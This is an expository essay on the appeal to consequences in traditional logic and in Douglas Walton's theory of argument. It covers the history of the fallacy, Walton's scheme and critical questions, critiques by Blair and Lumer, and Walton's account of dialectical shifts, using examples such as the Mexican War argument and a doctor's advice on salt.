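# Appeal to consequences in traditional logic and in Douglas Walton's theory of argument

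## What an appeal to consequences is and how logic books have treated it

A surveyor tells the owner of a house that the foundations may have a crack. The owner answers that there cannot be a crack, because repairing one would cost more than the family has. This reply is an appeal to consequences, an argument that a claim is true or false because its consequences would be good or bad. Logic books that list it class it as an informal fallacy, a bad argument whose fault is easier to show in plain language than in logical symbols. They often give it a Latin name, *argumentum ad consequentiam*. It closely resembles reasoning about what to do in light of the consequences, which nobody could do without. The size of the repair bill is a good reason to get a second opinion or put off buying a car, but it has no bearing on whether the crack is there.

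### The two forms

Let P be the disputed claim and Q its consequence. The argument then takes one of two forms:

- If P, then Q. Q would be good. So P is true.
- If P, then Q. Q would be bad. So P is false.

The owner of the house used the second. An owner who insisted that the foundations must be sound because the house would then sell at a profit would be using the first.

In both forms the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If a lottery ticket has won the jackpot, its holder is rich, and being rich would be good, but most tickets lose. If a lump is malignant, the patient will need surgery, and the surgery would be bad, but some lumps are malignant. To make the argument valid, an arguer would have to add a premise such as "nothing bad is ever the case" or "whatever would be good is the case". Hardly anyone would accept either premise if it were stated, which is presumably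 why people who argue this way leave it out.

The first form is more flawed than the second. Replacing "bad" with "false" in the second form makes it valid: if P then Q, Q is false, so P is false. Logicians call this *modus tollens*. Replacing "good" with "true" in the first form gives "if P then Q, Q is true, so P is true", which is still invalid. Stock's *Deductive Logic*, an Oxford textbook of 1888, repeats Aristotle's example: if it has rained the ground is wet, but wet ground does not prove that it has rained. So even an arguer who could show that the good result had come about would not have proved P.

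The value of an outcome is sometimes evidence about the facts. If every member of a town council stands to gain from a new stadium, it is fair to guess that the council will probably approve it, since a benefit can be a motive and people act on motives. But this inference rests on a causal premise, that the members want the stadium and have the power to approve it, and anyone who doubts that premise can investigate it. The family's bank balance has no such causal connection to the concrete.

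### Two sound arguments that look like it

Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) argue in *And then you are left holding the baby!* that people get away with this fallacy, even though the mistake seems plain, because each of its two variants closely resembles a respectable form of argument.

One of these is *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by deriving something false from it. Van Eemeren and Garssen invented a pair of examples to show how little it differs from an appeal to consequences. Both arguments say that evolutionism cannot be right, because according to it humans would be descendants of the apes. The first adds that this would be a horrible idea, and the second adds that genetic research shows it is certainly not the case. Both reach the same conclusion, which is a claim about facts, but the last premise is a value judgment in the first argument and a claim about facts in the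 second. Van Eemeren and Garssen point out that the claim about genetics is wrong, but the second argument is still valid, and a critic can test it by checking the genetics. Deciding whether descent from apes is horrible would not help a critic of the first argument find out whether it happened.

The word "absurd" makes the two easy to confuse. An arguer who says "we would be descendants of the apes, and that is absurd" may mean that the idea is untrue or that it is awful, and a listener who assumes good faith will tend to hear the first, which is the better argument. *Ad consequentiam*, a dictionary entry on the website of the French research group ICAR, says a consequence may count as absurd because it leads to a contradiction, because it is psychologically or morally undesirable, or because it runs against the speaker's own interests and values. Of these, only a contradiction refutes the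 claim that led to it.

The owner of the house could have used a real reductio. If a crack ran through the foundations, the cellar would have taken in water during last month's rain. The cellar is dry, so there is probably no crack. This is also an argument from what would follow if the claim were true, but it depends on whether the consequence occurred, regardless of what the owner wants.

The other look-alike is pragmatic argumentation, the Amsterdam theorists' name for recommending an action by its results. Van Eemeren and Garssen lay it out this way: action X should be carried out, because X leads to a positive result Y, and an action that leads to such a result should be carried out. If the surveyor was right, for example, the family should have the foundations repaired this summer, because a winter of frost will widen the crack. The value of the outcome is relevant here because the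 family can choose whether to repair, though not whether the crack exists, and what makes one choice better than another is, at least in large part, its results.

Pragmatic argumentation and the fallacious appeal to consequences both rest on a prediction and a judgment of whether the predicted result is good or bad, but they differ in the kind of conclusion. In pragmatic argumentation, the standpoint (the position the arguer defends) is prescriptive, meaning that it concerns what should be done. In an appeal to consequences, it is descriptive and concerns how things are. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the example of someone who says that research into differences in intelligence between races cannot be right because its results will lead to discrimination. If the conclusion were instead "this research should not receive public money", the same premise would be a relevant reason, though a critic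 might still find it weak. The original sentence is also ambiguous, because "right" can mean either "correct" or "morally acceptable".

### Senses of "consequence"

Part of the trouble is that the English word "consequence" has kept both meanings of the Latin *consequentia*. ICAR explains that the Latin word could mean what comes after something in space or time, with or without a causal link, or what follows logically. If all the tenants have moved out, a logical consequence is that the tenant on the third floor has moved out. The first fact implies the second but doesn't cause it. If all the tenants move out, a causal consequence may be that the pipes freeze.

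An appeal to consequences can start from an implication, as reductio does, or from an effect, as pragmatic argumentation does. The theory of evolution implies that humans descended from apes, but it did not cause that descent. A crack, by contrast, causes a repair bill. The fallacy is the same in both cases because the arguer infers whether P is true from whether Q is good or bad.

Effects can be evidence of what caused them. ICAR describes an investigator who finds that, after a large sum was stolen from a man called Paul, a friend of Paul's began to spend heavily with no change in income. The investigator reasons back from a later event to a possible cause. This reasoning is fallible but sensible, and some writers would also call it an argument *ad consequentiam*, because it argues from what came afterwards. It does not depend on whether the spending was good or bad.

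The consequences an arguer mentions may follow from the claim being true or from people believing or saying it, and this distinction matters for later disputes. Van Eemeren and Garssen quote two German prisoners, captured by the Soviet army around the defeat at Stalingrad, whom the historian Antony Beevor describes. One said that if Germany lost the war there was nothing to hope for, which is about the effect of losing. The other, an airman, said that they had to believe Germany would win, or there was no use in going on, which is at least partly about what the belief did for them. The effects of believing or saying a claim have even less bearing on whether it is true, since a belief can comfort or harm people either way. Taken literally, the airman's conclusion is that they must believe Germany will win, not that it will, and that is close to a conclusion about what to do.

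### From Aristotle to Hume

People sometimes say that "classical logic" treats the appeal to consequences as a fallacy. Here the phrase has to mean the traditional teaching of logic in handbooks from Aristotle onward, because the formal system that logicians now mostly call "classical logic" has no rule about fallacies of this kind. The record of the handbook tradition is patchier than the word "classical" suggests.

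Aristotle recommends arguing from results in a passage of the *Rhetoric* (1399a) that Douglas Walton quotes in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009). Aristotle observes that most human affairs have both good and bad results, so a speaker can use the results to exhort or dissuade, accuse or defend, praise or blame. For example, education brings the evil of being envied and the good of being wise, so one speaker may argue that we should not be educated and another that we should. Aristotle lists this as a "topic", which Walton explains as a defeasible pattern of argument, meaning that further information can overturn the support it gives. The pattern has to be defeasible because it yields opposite advice depending on which result the speaker picks. The example also shows that Aristotle had in mind conclusions about what to do, since neither speaker tries to prove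 a fact about education from the pleasantness of its results.

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* describes thirteen ways a refutation can go wrong, and judging a claim by how welcome its results are is not one of them. Despite its similar name, the "fallacy of the consequent" on his list is a different mistake, such as inferring that it has rained because the ground is wet. The closest fallacy on the list is probably *ignoratio elenchi*, in which someone gives a good argument for the wrong conclusion. Later writers put many arguments that resemble appeals to consequences under that heading.

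The *Port-Royal Logic*, which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole published in 1662 as *Logic, or the Art of Thinking*, came closer to describing the appeal to consequences. According to the argumentation scholar Dufour, it seems to be the first book to depart seriously from the Aristotelian account of fallacies. Arnauld and Nicole treated errors in scientific subjects separately from errors in everyday life. They traced many everyday errors to self-love, interest and passion, which lead people to judge things by how those things affect them, until truth and usefulness come to seem the same. This describes the house owner's thinking very well, but it describes a motive. Someone can believe a thing because it is convenient and still offer different reasons for it in public, whereas in an appeal to consequences the convenience is itself the stated premise.

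David Hume objected to the appeal to consequences itself in section VIII of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which is about free will and necessity. He complained that philosophers commonly try to refute a hypothesis by pointing to its danger to religion and morality, and said they should stop. He held that an opinion is certainly false if it leads to absurdities, but may be true even if its consequences are dangerous. This distinguishes reductio ad absurdum from the fallacy. Hume also defended his doctrine of necessity against the charge of danger, arguing later in the section that it does morality no harm and is in fact essential to it.

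### The name, and the modern lists

Hume did not name the mistake, and neither did the writers of his time who were giving Latin names to other kinds of argument. John Locke had started this practice in 1690 with the arguments *ad verecundiam*, *ad ignorantiam* and *ad hominem* (roughly, to modesty, to ignorance and to the person), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*. In 1724 Isaac Watts added appeals to faith, to passion and to the passions of a crowd. Later writers called these arguments fallacies, but Locke and Watts did not. In 1888 Stock listed five *ad* arguments that were by then usually included under *ignoratio elenchi*, among them *ad baculum*, the appeal to the stick, but not *ad consequentiam*. Walton's 1999 paper *Historical Origins of Argumentum ad Consequentiam* examines where the name came from.

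Nicholas Rescher's textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1964) warned that, logically speaking, the bad results of rejecting a thesis or the benefits of accepting it can be "entirely irrelevant", and classed the argument as a fallacy of relevance. The now standard example, which Walton takes from Rescher, defends the justice of the Mexican War on the ground that questioning it would help the enemy. The verdict of irrelevance is surely correct for cases like that, but it doesn't explain much. Calling a premise irrelevant means that it gives no support to the conclusion, so the label doesn't help a student who can already see that.

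Reference works still disagree about whether the fallacy deserves its own entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers fifteen "core" fallacies, guided by the selection in Irving Copi's 1961 textbook, and the appeal to consequences is not one of them. The same underlying mistake appears under other headings. In the encyclopedia's examples, a threat of eviction gives a tenant a reason to join a demonstration but is irrelevant as evidence that a certain candidate is the best one for public office, and a family's past suffering is no evidence that a man did not embezzle paintings. Both arguments use a consideration relevant to deciding what to do as a ground for belief. An editor who already lists appeals to threats and pity may see little need for a more general entry.

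Other works treat the appeal to consequences as a separate fallacy. *Bad Arguments* (Arp, Barbone and Bruce 2019), a collection of short chapters on a hundred fallacies, includes David Vander Laan's "Adverse Consequences" among the fallacies of relevance. That title covers only the second of the two forms, the appeal to bad consequences. The book has separate chapters on appeals to force or fear and appeals to pity. The popular website Logically Fallacious also lists the appeal to consequences, but makes an exception for consequences of actions, on the ground that these are more a warning than an argument. The exception is right but the reason is odd, since "If you keep doing that I will take your watch, so you should stop" has a premise and a conclusion like any other argument. It is not an example of this fallacy because its conclusion is about what to do.

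Some of this untidiness is common to the study of fallacies as a whole. Charles Hamblin, in a 1970 book quoted in Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*, called the standard textbook treatment of fallacies "as debased, worn-out and as dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined", and complained that it was bound to tradition yet lacked historical sense. An inherited list of names, each with a stock example, was unlikely to show how to tell a bad argument from a similar but reasonable one.

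Authors also disagree about what the name *argumentum ad consequentiam* covers. Van Eemeren and Garssen reserve it for the fallacy. ICAR objects that the usual definition, judging a hypothesis by whether its results are desirable, is misleadingly narrow, and would extend the name to pragmatic arguments and reductio. Walton also uses it broadly, for any argument from good or bad results, so he can hold that an *argumentum ad consequentiam* is often reasonable without defending replies like the owner's about the foundations.

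## Walton's scheme for argument from consequences

Douglas Walton was a Canadian philosopher who worked from the 1980s until his death in 2020 on arguments that logic books had classed as fallacies. He held that many of them are reasonable patterns that people sometimes misuse. He described these patterns with argumentation schemes. Each scheme sets out the premises and conclusion of a common kind of everyday argument, together with critical questions that an opponent can ask about it. The idea of giving each scheme its own questions came from Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis.

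Walton, Reed and Macagno illustrate the method in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) with two hikers, Helen and Bob. Bob sees tracks that look like a bear's and concludes that a bear has passed along the trail. Pranksters could have made the tracks, but without evidence of a prank, Helen should provisionally accept the conclusion if she accepts the premises. She can also ask a critical question, such as whether something else would explain the tracks better. If Bob has no adequate answer, she no longer has to accept his conclusion, but a good answer later would restore the argument's original weight.

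### The two forms and the three questions

The scheme for argument from consequences has a positive and a negative form. Walton published both in 1996 and quoted them again in the 2009 paper on dialectical shifts:

- If A is brought about, good consequences will plausibly occur. So A should be brought about.
- If A is brought about, bad consequences will plausibly occur. So A should not be brought about.

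Three critical questions apply to both forms. How likely are the consequences? What evidence is there that A would lead to them? Are there consequences of the opposite value that also matter? Citing the consequences creates a presumption for or against A, but the argument is in doubt if an opponent asks one of these questions and doesn't get an adequate answer.

The wording in the 2008 book is slightly different. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli quotes the positive form of the scheme in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022). The word "plausibly" is now in brackets, and the first question is about "likelihood" instead of "probability or plausibility". Only the question about evidence changed in substance. In 1996 it was what evidence, if any, supported the prediction. In 2008 it is also whether that evidence is sufficient for the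 strength of the claim, so an arguer needs more evidence to say that something will happen than to say that it may. Walton probably did not think the difference important, since the 2009 paper has the older wording.

In both versions the conclusion is about whether to bring something about, so a claim of fact does not fit. Suppose the owner of the house with the suspect foundations used the negative form, with the crack as A. The premise would be that bringing about a crack would have bad consequences, and the conclusion would be that nobody should bring one about, which leaves open whether there is already a crack. If A were instead *believing* in the crack, the conclusion would be about what the family should believe, like the captured airman's. Bezou-Vrakatseli classifies arguments with a key of yes-or-no questions, and one of the questions leading to this scheme is whether the conclusion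 is about a course of action.

### The doctor's advice on salt

Walton's example is a doctor who says that eating too much salt raises blood pressure, that this is bad for the patient, and that the patient therefore shouldn't eat too much salt. The negative form has a single premise, which the doctor splits into a prediction (blood pressure will rise) and a value judgment (this is bad for the patient). Nobody should eat too much of anything, so the advice is informative only if A is the amount of salt the patient eats now.

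The patient might first ask how likely the rise is. Salt affects some people's blood pressure more than others', so "it happens to many people who eat as you do" is a weaker answer than "it has happened to you". If the patient had already avoided salty food for two months and their blood pressure had not changed, the prediction would look wrong for this patient, and the argument would fail.

If asked for evidence, the doctor could cite clinical trials or the patient's own readings. Saying only that everybody knows salt is bad would give the patient little reason to change, though the prediction might still be true. By the 2008 standard, evidence that salt sometimes raises blood pressure would support the claim that it may raise the patient's, but not that it will.

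An answer to the question about opposite consequences can defeat the argument even when the doctor's premises are true. Bland food is a reason to hesitate, but probably not a good enough reason to ignore the advice. But a patient with Addison's disease, whose body loses too much salt, could become dangerously ill by cutting back, so the advice would be wrong for that patient even if salt raises blood pressure.

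The three questions don't cover whether the cited consequence is actually bad, though an opponent can still dispute that value judgment. For example, people who faint because their blood pressure is too low might welcome a rise.

### Related schemes

The most closely related scheme is practical reasoning, in which a person has a goal, sees that an action is a means to it, and concludes that he or she ought, practically speaking, to carry it out. The patient's goal might be to avoid a stroke, and eating less salt would be a means. Walton lists five critical questions for this scheme, concerning conflicting goals, other means to the same goal, which means is the most efficient, whether the action is possible, and what other consequences it would have. An objector who answers the last question by pointing to a bad side effect is using the negative form of argument from consequences.

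The scheme for argument from consequences has no counterpart to the questions about other means, and this is a gap. If a pill would lower the patient's blood pressure as effectively as a change of diet, that matters to the decision, but it does not answer any of the three questions.

Argument from values concerns the choice of goals. A value that a person judges positive is a reason to keep a goal it supports, and a value judged negative is a reason to give a goal up. A patient who values a long life has a reason to keep the goal of low blood pressure, while one who hates fussing over health has a reason to drop it. Both could accept the same prediction about salt and still disagree about whether to eat salty food. Walton treats all these schemes as a cluster and leaves their exact relations to future research.

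Walton and colleagues mention that Walton's 1996 list also included several types of slippery slope argument. These extend the negative form into a chain, in which a harmless-looking first step leads to another and eventually to disaster, so nobody should take the first step. The question about likelihood is especially damaging here because every link has to hold. If each of five links has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the disaster is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

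Argument from threat is a special case of the negative form. The speaker says that bad consequences will follow if the hearer does A, that he can cause them, and that he will. He concludes that the hearer had better not do A. For Walton, this commitment to cause the harm distinguishes a threat from a warning. The doctor who predicts high blood pressure is giving a warning. A doctor who promised to drop the patient from the practice for eating crisps would be making a threat, and the likelihood of the bad consequence would depend on the doctor's resolve instead of the patient's health. Walton considers *ad baculum* arguments of this kind fallacious only under certain conditions, one of which is a particular kind of dialectical shift, or change in the type of conversation.

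### Where the scheme gets its force

In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, J. Anthony Blair (1998) admired Walton's project but found his account incomplete. Blair asked whether the schemes describe how people argue or prescribe how they should. If they are descriptions, Walton has to explain why anyone should accept the conclusions, because a way of arguing can be common even if the premises don't support the conclusion. If they are prescriptions, he has to say what principles they rest on. As far as Blair could tell, Walton's 1996 book addressed neither problem.

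Blair also asked how Walton had chosen the critical questions and how anyone could know that a list of them was complete. This is a fair challenge to the scheme for argument from consequences, because its list has no question about alternatives or about whether the consequences are really good or bad.

Blair also thought that Walton understated the strength of presumptive reasoning, the kind that the schemes capture, by describing it as inherently tentative. Blair imagined a doctor who prescribes ibuprofen for an arthritic knee. The doctor has examined the inside of the joint and is an expert on such knees, the prescription is standard, and nothing makes the drug unsafe for this patient. New information could in principle overturn the conclusion that the patient should take it, but the inference is not weak. The advice about salt could be just as strong if the doctor had good answers to all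 the questions.

Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in a paper also called *Argumentation Schemes*, give two justifications for using schemes. One is inductive. Researchers draft a scheme from the literature, adjust it until it fits a large number of real arguments, and show that the pattern is important in actual discourse. Argument from consequences easily meets this standard, since its positive and negative forms were among the most prominent schemes when Bezou-Vrakatseli annotated moral debates from the website Kialo. But this prominence does not answer Blair, because fallacies can be common too.

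The other justification, from a 2013 paper by Walton and Giovanni Sartor, is practical. People often have to act before they can collect all the evidence, since delay uses up time and money. They can reasonably use a scheme if it serves their goals better than using none, and better than the other schemes they have. This justification is more promising, but it is itself an argument from good consequences, so it can hardly reassure someone who doubts such arguments.

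Walton and Sartor saw the risk of circularity and proposed to avoid it by relying on basic patterns of inference that everybody recognizes intuitively. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, Christoph Lumer (2022) objects that such patterns are too weak to support the schemes, and that Walton and Sartor only sketched the justification for a single scheme, argument from expert opinion.

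### Whether the scheme justifies its conclusions

Lumer argues more broadly that most of Walton's schemes do not justify their conclusions. By his standard, the premises of a good argument must guarantee that the conclusion is true, close to the truth or probably true. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer (2016) counted 104 schemes and sub-schemes in the 2008 book and judged 79 of them invalid. He thought that 18 of these would be easy to repair, mostly by adding premises, but that 57 would not. The 57 included nearly all the schemes for practical arguments, because he considered their whole structure unsuitable.

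Of the practical schemes, Lumer analyzes practical reasoning in detail, but he also counts argument from consequences as one, and he holds that none of the practical schemes in the book is valid. His main objection is that the scheme contains no method for weighing the further consequences that a critical question may reveal. Most actions have further relevant consequences, and whether these are a reason to drop the action depends on how important they are. The objection applies equally to the question about opposite consequences. A patient may learn that eating less salt means a lower risk of stroke and duller meals, and Walton's scheme has no rule for comparing the two.

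Lumer's alternative comes from decision theory. He calculates the desirability of an action, u, as

u = uₑ + p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where uₑ is how desirable the action is in itself, and each p and u are the probability and desirability of one relevant consequence. The arguer does this for every option worth considering and recommends the one with the highest total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient values the pleasure of salty food at 5 and a stroke at −100. If the chance of a stroke is 10 percent on the present diet, that diet scores 5 − 10 = −5. If eating less salt cuts the chance to 6 percent but removes the pleasure, the new diet scores −6, and the patient should keep the present one. If it cuts the chance to 4 percent, the new diet scores −4, and the patient should change. A pill that cut the chance to 4 percent on the present diet but caused a nuisance worth −1 would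 score 5 − 1 − 4 = 0, which is better than either diet. Walton's scheme gives the same presumption against salt in all these cases.

Few patients could supply such numbers. Lumer accepts that people in everyday arguments will say "quite bad" or "very probable" and leave out some premises, provided that the full argument they are abbreviating is valid.

The conclusion of Lumer's calculation, that a certain action is the best one available to a certain person, can be true or false. So the truth of at least one kind of claim does depend on how good the consequences are. This doesn't support the homeowner's argument, because the homeowner's claim is about concrete, not about which action is best.

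Lumer also disagrees with Walton about the role of critical questions. He agrees that they help people find an argument's weak points, but denies that its quality can depend on whether anyone asks them. Bad medical advice does not become good because the patient is too shy to question it, and a doctor who cannot produce the evidence on the spot may still be right. Ian Dove replied that a reader with no opponent at hand can imagine one. Lumer answered that the argument's quality would still depend on whether the objection is correct, not on how the imaginary exchange turns out. Walton told Lumer in 2012 that a consistent computer program, Carneades, had implemented the schemes. Lumer replied that the program would run a fallacious scheme just as well.

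The objection about weighing is the most serious of these. In 2018 Macagno and Walton combined several practical schemes into a larger structure, but, as Lumer points out, they still left out probabilities and better alternatives. The objection shows that an argument from consequences seldom settles a decision by itself, but Walton claimed only that the cited consequences create a presumption, which an opponent can overturn.

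## How Walton tells a fallacious use from a reasonable one

Both reasonable and fallacious arguments can fit Walton's scheme for argument from consequences. In the 2009 paper on dialectical shifts, Walton looks for a test to distinguish them and tries it on seven short examples. The main one is Rescher's, about the justice of the Mexican War (1846–1848).

Walton agrees with Rescher that the argument is irrelevant, but finds it tricky to show exactly why. His explanation has an inferential level, which concerns the step from premises to conclusion, and a dialectical level, which concerns the conversation in which someone takes that step.

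### The wrong conclusion

Let A be the claim that the United States had justice on its side. The arguer gives two reasons, that questioning A is unpatriotic and that it would comfort the enemy by spreading defeatism. The second needs an unstated premise, presumably that comforting the enemy is bad. Neither reason supports A. Citizens' doubts can help the enemy even when their country's war is unjust, and they might help even more if they were well founded.

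Both reasons do support a different conclusion, that the listener should not question A in public. Walton calls this conclusion A+. The argument for A+ is an ordinary argument from bad consequences, and an opponent can dispute it by asking, for example, whether a debate about an old war would really demoralize anyone. According to Walton, the arguer had to prove A but argued for A+ instead, a mistake close to Aristotle's *ignoratio elenchi*.

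A and A+ are easy to confuse because they share most of their words, but A is about a war and A+ is about what people should say about it. Walton and Macagno (2007) give a parallel example in *The Fallaciousness of Threats*. Karl wants his son Bob to eat his vegetables. If Karl says Bob will get no dessert unless he eats them, Bob has a reason to eat them. If Karl says Bob will get no dessert unless he *says* that vegetables are good for him, Bob has a reason to say so, but no better reason to think it is true. Walton and Macagno accept that the first threat may be legitimate bargaining. They count the second as a fallacy because Karl was trying to convince Bob that vegetables are good for him.

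The same confusion arises with works of art. Critics have accused the film *A Clockwork Orange* of promoting violence. If they are right, Walton says, that may be a reason to restrict who can see it, but it does not show that the film is bad art.

### The wrong kind of discussion

A and A+ look so different side by side that Walton wonders why the argument would fool anyone. He answers that the purpose of the conversation changes without the participants noticing.

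In 1995 Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue: persuasion, deliberation, negotiation, inquiry, information-seeking and the quarrel. They defined each type by the situation it starts from, what each participant wants, and the purpose of the dialogue as a whole. The types are ideal models, and real conversations may not match them exactly.

A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinions. One person defends a claim, another doubts or denies it, and they try to settle the matter by argument. A deliberation dialogue starts from a need to act and an open question, such as where to go for dinner, and aims to find the group's best available course of action. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton adds that people in a persuasion dialogue present only the information that helps their own side, whereas people who deliberate have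 to share what they know and want. The topic of a persuasion dialogue also stays fixed, while a deliberation can move from one problem to the next.

Whoever makes a claim in a persuasion dialogue takes on a burden of persuasion, the duty to support the claim. A full description of the burden includes who bears it, how strong an argument it requires, and what kind of argument. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt by evidence. In a discussion of the Mexican War, the person who says that the United States was in the right bears the burden, and the relevant arguments are about such things as who started the fighting and what territory each side claimed. A prediction about the enemy's morale, however certain, is the wrong kind of argument.

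The fallacy begins when the arguer asserts A and someone doubts it. The arguer should then give evidence for A, but instead gives a reason for not raising the question. That reason would be useful in a deliberation about whether to discuss the war, but nobody had proposed such a deliberation. If the listener accepts the reason, the discussion of A stops and the assertion remains unsupported.

For Walton, the fallacy is to offer a prudential argument (one about what it would be wise to do) as if it met the burden of persuasion. Failing to meet that burden is not in itself a fallacy. Someone who offers poor historical evidence for a claim also fails to meet it, but has at least addressed the question. Because a prudential argument may look reasonable in the conversation as it now stands, a critic has to trace the conversation back to its original purpose and judge the argument by that.

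### When a change of dialogue is legitimate

Many dialectical shifts, or changes in the type of dialogue, are helpful. In one of Walton's examples, a legislature is debating whether to build a dam. Before voting, the members hear from engineers, ecologists, accountants and people whose property the dam might affect. This shifts them from deliberation to an information-seeking dialogue, and they can return to deliberating with a better understanding of the dam's cost and effects. Walton and Krabbe call this an embedding, because the second dialogue serves the purpose of the first. A discussion of the enemy's morale does not serve a discussion of the Mexican War in this way, because it does not help anyone learn which side was in the right.

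In another example, a finance minister defending a tax exemption offers to stop opposing a bill the critics would profit from, provided they do not move for penalties. The offer turns a persuasion dialogue into a negotiation and leaves the exemption undefended. The critics might gladly accept, so both parties' consent is not enough to make a shift legitimate.

Walton borrows stricter conditions from a formal system by Simon Wells and Chris Reed. In that system, a person who wants to leave a persuasion dialogue must first defend their own claim and then ask to leave, and the other person can decline. The defender of the Mexican War could have met these conditions by setting out the historical case, finding the listener unmoved, and then suggesting that they not argue about it in public while the country had enemies to fight. The listener could agree and still think the war had been unjust.

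### The eight features

Walton lists eight features that help to identify the fallacious use. Several overlap, and they come to roughly four:

- The conversation has shifted, and specifically from persuasion to deliberation.
- The shift does not help to resolve the original disagreement, and the new argument does not meet the burden of persuasion.
- The parties did not agree to the shift, and the arguer neither cited nor satisfied a rule that would allow it.
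- The argument supports the wrong conclusion, and the subject has changed from A to whether people should question A. Walton calls a dialogue about another dialogue a meta-dialogue.

Walton does not say how many of these an argument must have to be a fallacy. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007) had already made a similar complaint in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*. They could not tell whether he meant two of his earlier criteria for a legitimate shift to be necessary or sufficient: that it should not block the goals of the old dialogue, and that both parties should agree to it.

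The unmet burden of proof is surely the most important feature. A historian who had already given good evidence for A would do little harm by adding a remark about morale. The move to a meta-dialogue matters much less, and some appeals to consequences don't involve one. The owner of the house with the suspect foundations, for example, was talking about the effects of a crack, not the effects of discussing it. Walton's contrast between A and A+ works best when the bad consequences come from questioning a claim. When they come from the claim's being true, it is simpler to object that the arguer did not give the evidence the claim required.

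### Riots and drinking

In another of Walton's examples, someone argues that the verdict should be guilty because there will be riots if the defendant goes free. Walton treats a trial as a kind of persuasion dialogue about whether the defendant committed the crime. The riots may well happen, but a forecast of riots is not evidence of what the defendant did. The argument is therefore fallacious for much the same reasons as the one about the Mexican War. The forecast does support other decisions, such as holding the trial elsewhere or changing its date.

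In a related example, a motorcycle gang threatens to kill a juror. The juror knows that the threat has no bearing on the evidence, but is afraid and asks to leave the jury. Walton thinks there are grounds for calling the gang's threat a fallacy because it is irrelevant to the trial, even though it may deceive nobody. The juror has still reasoned well, drawing a conclusion about personal safety and none about the defendant's guilt.

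In the drinking example, by contrast, someone tells a man that he should stop drinking unless he wants to die young like his father. Walton finds no shift here because, as far as one can tell, the speaker is giving advice from the start. The man can still ask whether his father died young, whether drink was the cause, and whether he and his father drank similar amounts or reacted to alcohol in the same way. The answers may show that the argument is weak, but Walton does not think an unsupported premise is enough to make an argument fallacious.

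For Walton, an argument from consequences may be reasonable in its context, weak but not fallacious, or fallacious. The advice about drinking could be reasonable or weak, depending on the facts about the father, and better information could make a weak version strong. The argument about the riots would be fallacious even with better information. If the police could prove that an acquittal would lead to a week of riots, that would still be no reason to think the defendant guilty, though it would be an excellent reason to move the trial.

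### How much a short text can show

The test depends on knowing which type of dialogue the speakers were having, and Walton admits that the Mexican War example contains very little evidence of this. No particular words show that the speakers were trying to settle a difference of opinion. He infers that they were because the first sentence is an assertion and the second seems to be a reply to somebody who has questioned it.

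This is a natural reading, but not the only one. The speaker could be a wartime newspaper editor explaining to colleagues, who all think the Mexican War was just, why the paper should turn down an article that questions it. They are already deliberating and A is common ground, so the same words make a reasonable argument. Walton and Macagno accept that verdicts can be uncertain in this way. They say that a critic who knows nothing about the type of dialogue or its setting can offer at most a hypothetical evaluation.

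Whether an appeal to consequences is fallacious can depend on the circumstances, even when the type of dialogue is clear. In Walton's example of a philosophy seminar, a professor tells a student to stop arguing against free will or fail the course. This is plainly out of place. But Walton thinks the professor could be justified in saying that the student will fail if the student keeps repeating an argument that the course has already shown to rest on a false assumption. He takes this point from a suggestion by Trevor Bench-Capon. The warning would then be reasonable as a comment on the student's work, though the prospect of failing would still not be evidence for free will.

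van Eemeren and Houtlosser doubt that the notion of a shift is needed at all. They ask why it is not enough to say that the argument is inappropriate in the dialogue the parties are having, and they suspect some circularity in the instructions for identifying the original dialogue. They also worry that the notion gives arguers an excuse, since anyone accused of a fallacy can claim to have been proposing a new type of dialogue. The excuse is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because the other person can decline the proposal and ask again for the evidence.

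In a chapter of *The Douglas Walton Reader* (Hundleby 2024), David Godden suggests that the shift in a conversation's purpose helps explain why a fallacy can be persuasive. Arguments of the same sort are legitimate in many other conversations, and a listener who misses the shift may judge the argument as if it belonged to one of those. This explains the deception well, but a critic can often find the mistake just by comparing what the arguer claimed with what the reasons support.

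Longer works are harder to judge. In *The Enemy at Home*, Dinesh D'Souza argued that left-leaning politicians, celebrities and activists helped cause terrorists' hatred of America by promoting values that traditional cultures find decadent. Walton sees a shift from the merits of those values to the effects of promoting them, and says such cases verge on the fallacious. But he does not condemn the whole argument, because a fair critic would have to examine each of the book's claims and the support for it.

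A book also has no second party who could accept or refuse a shift. Godden's chapter in Hundleby's collection recounts Blair's more general objection that many arguments address a distant or imagined audience, and that rules made for conversations may not suit them. Political debate raises a different problem because, as Macagno (2008) points out in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, the participants want both to persuade others and to make their opponents look bad. There may therefore be no single original purpose for a critic to go back to.

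### Why "fine for action, fallacious for fact" is only a rough rule

Most of Walton's examples fit the rule that arguments from consequences are fine for deciding what to do and fallacious for deciding what is true. But Walton describes the shift from persuasion to deliberation as only a hypothesis about cases he has not studied, and there are several reasons not to apply the rule mechanically.

People can try to persuade each other about actions. Walton's later chapter lists some topics from a debating website, such as whether colleges should ban fraternities. The debaters have no power to ban anything. They hold opposing opinions and are trying to win the argument, so they are having a persuasion dialogue, even though the topics sound like subjects for deliberation. They still ought to discuss the likely results of a ban, and an argument from consequences can help to meet the burden of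 persuasion. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013), in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, concede that the difference between persuasion about actions and deliberation is "not always obvious at first sight".

Godden and Wells (2022) argue in *Burdens of Proposing* that, as far as the burden of proof is concerned, persuasion dialogue and deliberation differ only in their starting point. In a persuasion dialogue someone arrives with a position to defend, while in a deliberation nobody has taken one yet. Walton had concluded that deliberation has no burden of proof of its own, and that one appears only when the participants shift into persuasion. Godden and Wells reply that people take on a burden whenever they take a position, in any type of dialogue.

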